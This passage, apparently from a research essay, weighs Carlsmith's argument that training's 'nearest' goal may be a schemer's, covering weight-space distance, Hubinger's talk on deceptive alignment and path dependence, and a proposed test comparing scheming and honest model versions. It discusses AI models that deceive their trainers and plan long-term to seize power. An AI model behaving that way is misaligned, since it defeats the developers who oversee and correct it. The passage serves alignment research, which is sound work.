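- SGD can't jump to a new goal. Each small change has to improve the reward, and it isn't clear that wanting coins for slightly longer brings any of the benefits of scheming.
- Training has already pushed the model towards goals that it rewards. Correcting a slightly wrong idea of honesty may be easier than turning it into a long-term plan to seize power.
- A real model may have no separate goal to edit. If its behaviour comes from a tangle of habits focused on the present episode, redirecting all of them towards the distant future could be a large change.

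Carlsmith comes away with substantial additional worry about scheming, but not with confidence that the nearest goal is a schemer's.

### What "nearest" has to mean

Carlsmith uses "nearness" to mean whichever change SGD will make, roughly the one in the direction of steepest improvement in reward. This avoids any claim about weight distance, but step 3 then comes close to assuming the conclusion. For the argument to add anything, there must be a way to tell which goal is nearest before seeing what training produces.

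Weight distance is one candidate, and it works in simple cases. If the plan-scoring model starts at (0, 0), gradient descent takes it to (0.5, 0.5), the closest point with zero loss. But the result depends on coordinates here too. If we replace the input for the user's approval, $x_2$, with $2x_2$, the model can still compute the same functions, and at (0, 0) it still gives every plan a score of zero.

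| Input and training method | Final weights | Reliance on user's good | Reliance on approval | Score of a harmful plan that the user will approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, gradient descent | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $2x_2$, gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $2x_2$, equal steps for both weights | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All three models have zero training loss. In both gradient-descent rows, training finds the closest solution in that row's coordinates, but the change of units makes the second model recommend the harmful plan. The third row imitates an optimizer such as Adam, and its solution isn't the closest in either set of coordinates.

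In a large network, the shape of the reward landscape can also keep training from reaching a nearby solution. A better solution may be a short distance away in a direction where the reward first falls, while another is farther away in a direction where the reward rises steadily. Training will tend towards the farther one. Carlsmith's first doubt is of this kind, and measuring the distance to a schemer's weights would not settle it.

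The training path is therefore closer to what would support the argument, but it is hard to predict, as Nadaf's results on the first training step showed.

Ease of learning is a third possibility. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a 2022 talk, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers how many changes a route requires and how much performance each change gains. He argues that making a model's existing goals long-term is a short, simple change that brings the full benefit at once, while teaching the model exactly what its developers want would take a long series of corrections with diminishing returns. Carlsmith doubts this contrast because it doesn't explain why SGD couldn't go straight to a max-reward goal that doesn't involve scheming.

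The talk uses the term "path dependence" for how much the route taken in training affects the result. If path dependence is high, models from different runs can behave alike on the training data and still generalise differently, as the fine-tuned BERT models did. If it is low, training finds much the same solution by any route, so the goal nearest to the model's early one has no special importance. Hubinger thought low path dependence slightly more likely, but he expected deceptive models in both cases, for different reasons.

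### How closely weight space and function space correspond

After the talk, a listener asked whether "model space" meant a model's behaviour or its parameters. Hubinger replied that the two don't quite match one to one, since a network can implement the same function in several ways, but that "it's pretty close". This approximation is good enough for much of the talk, because each weight setting determines one function, so a path through weight space is also a path through functions.

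Hubinger's remark is that weights and functions largely correspond, which doesn't mean that nearby weights give similar functions. The correspondence isn't good enough for measuring nearness, partly because of symmetries. Even a perfect one-to-one match wouldn't necessarily preserve distances. For example, if a network multiplies its input by $w^3$, every $w$ gives a different function, but raising $w$ from 0 to 0.1 changes the multiplier by 0.001, while raising it from 10 to 10.1 changes it by 30.3.

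### Testing the argument on one checkpoint

A defender of the nearest-goal argument can reply by dropping weight distance and asking instead which changes training makes easily from a given checkpoint. Researchers can answer that question by experiment. The closest existing example is Soligo and colleagues' pair of bad-advice models, in which training returned to the general solution once the KL penalty was removed.

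This supports the idea that training favours some solutions because they are easier to reach, and that the easier solution can be worse. Nearness in weights is not reassuring here, since the worse solution was typically the nearer one. But neither solution involved scheming, and both models misbehaved openly.

A direct test would need two versions of one model that earn the same reward, only one of which schemes. Researchers could then measure how far the weights must move to reach each version and how much reward the model gains along the way, and check whether ordinary training moves towards either. They could build the scheming version deliberately, but that wouldn't show that small steps that each increase reward lead there from an ordinary checkpoint, which Carlsmith's step 3 requires.
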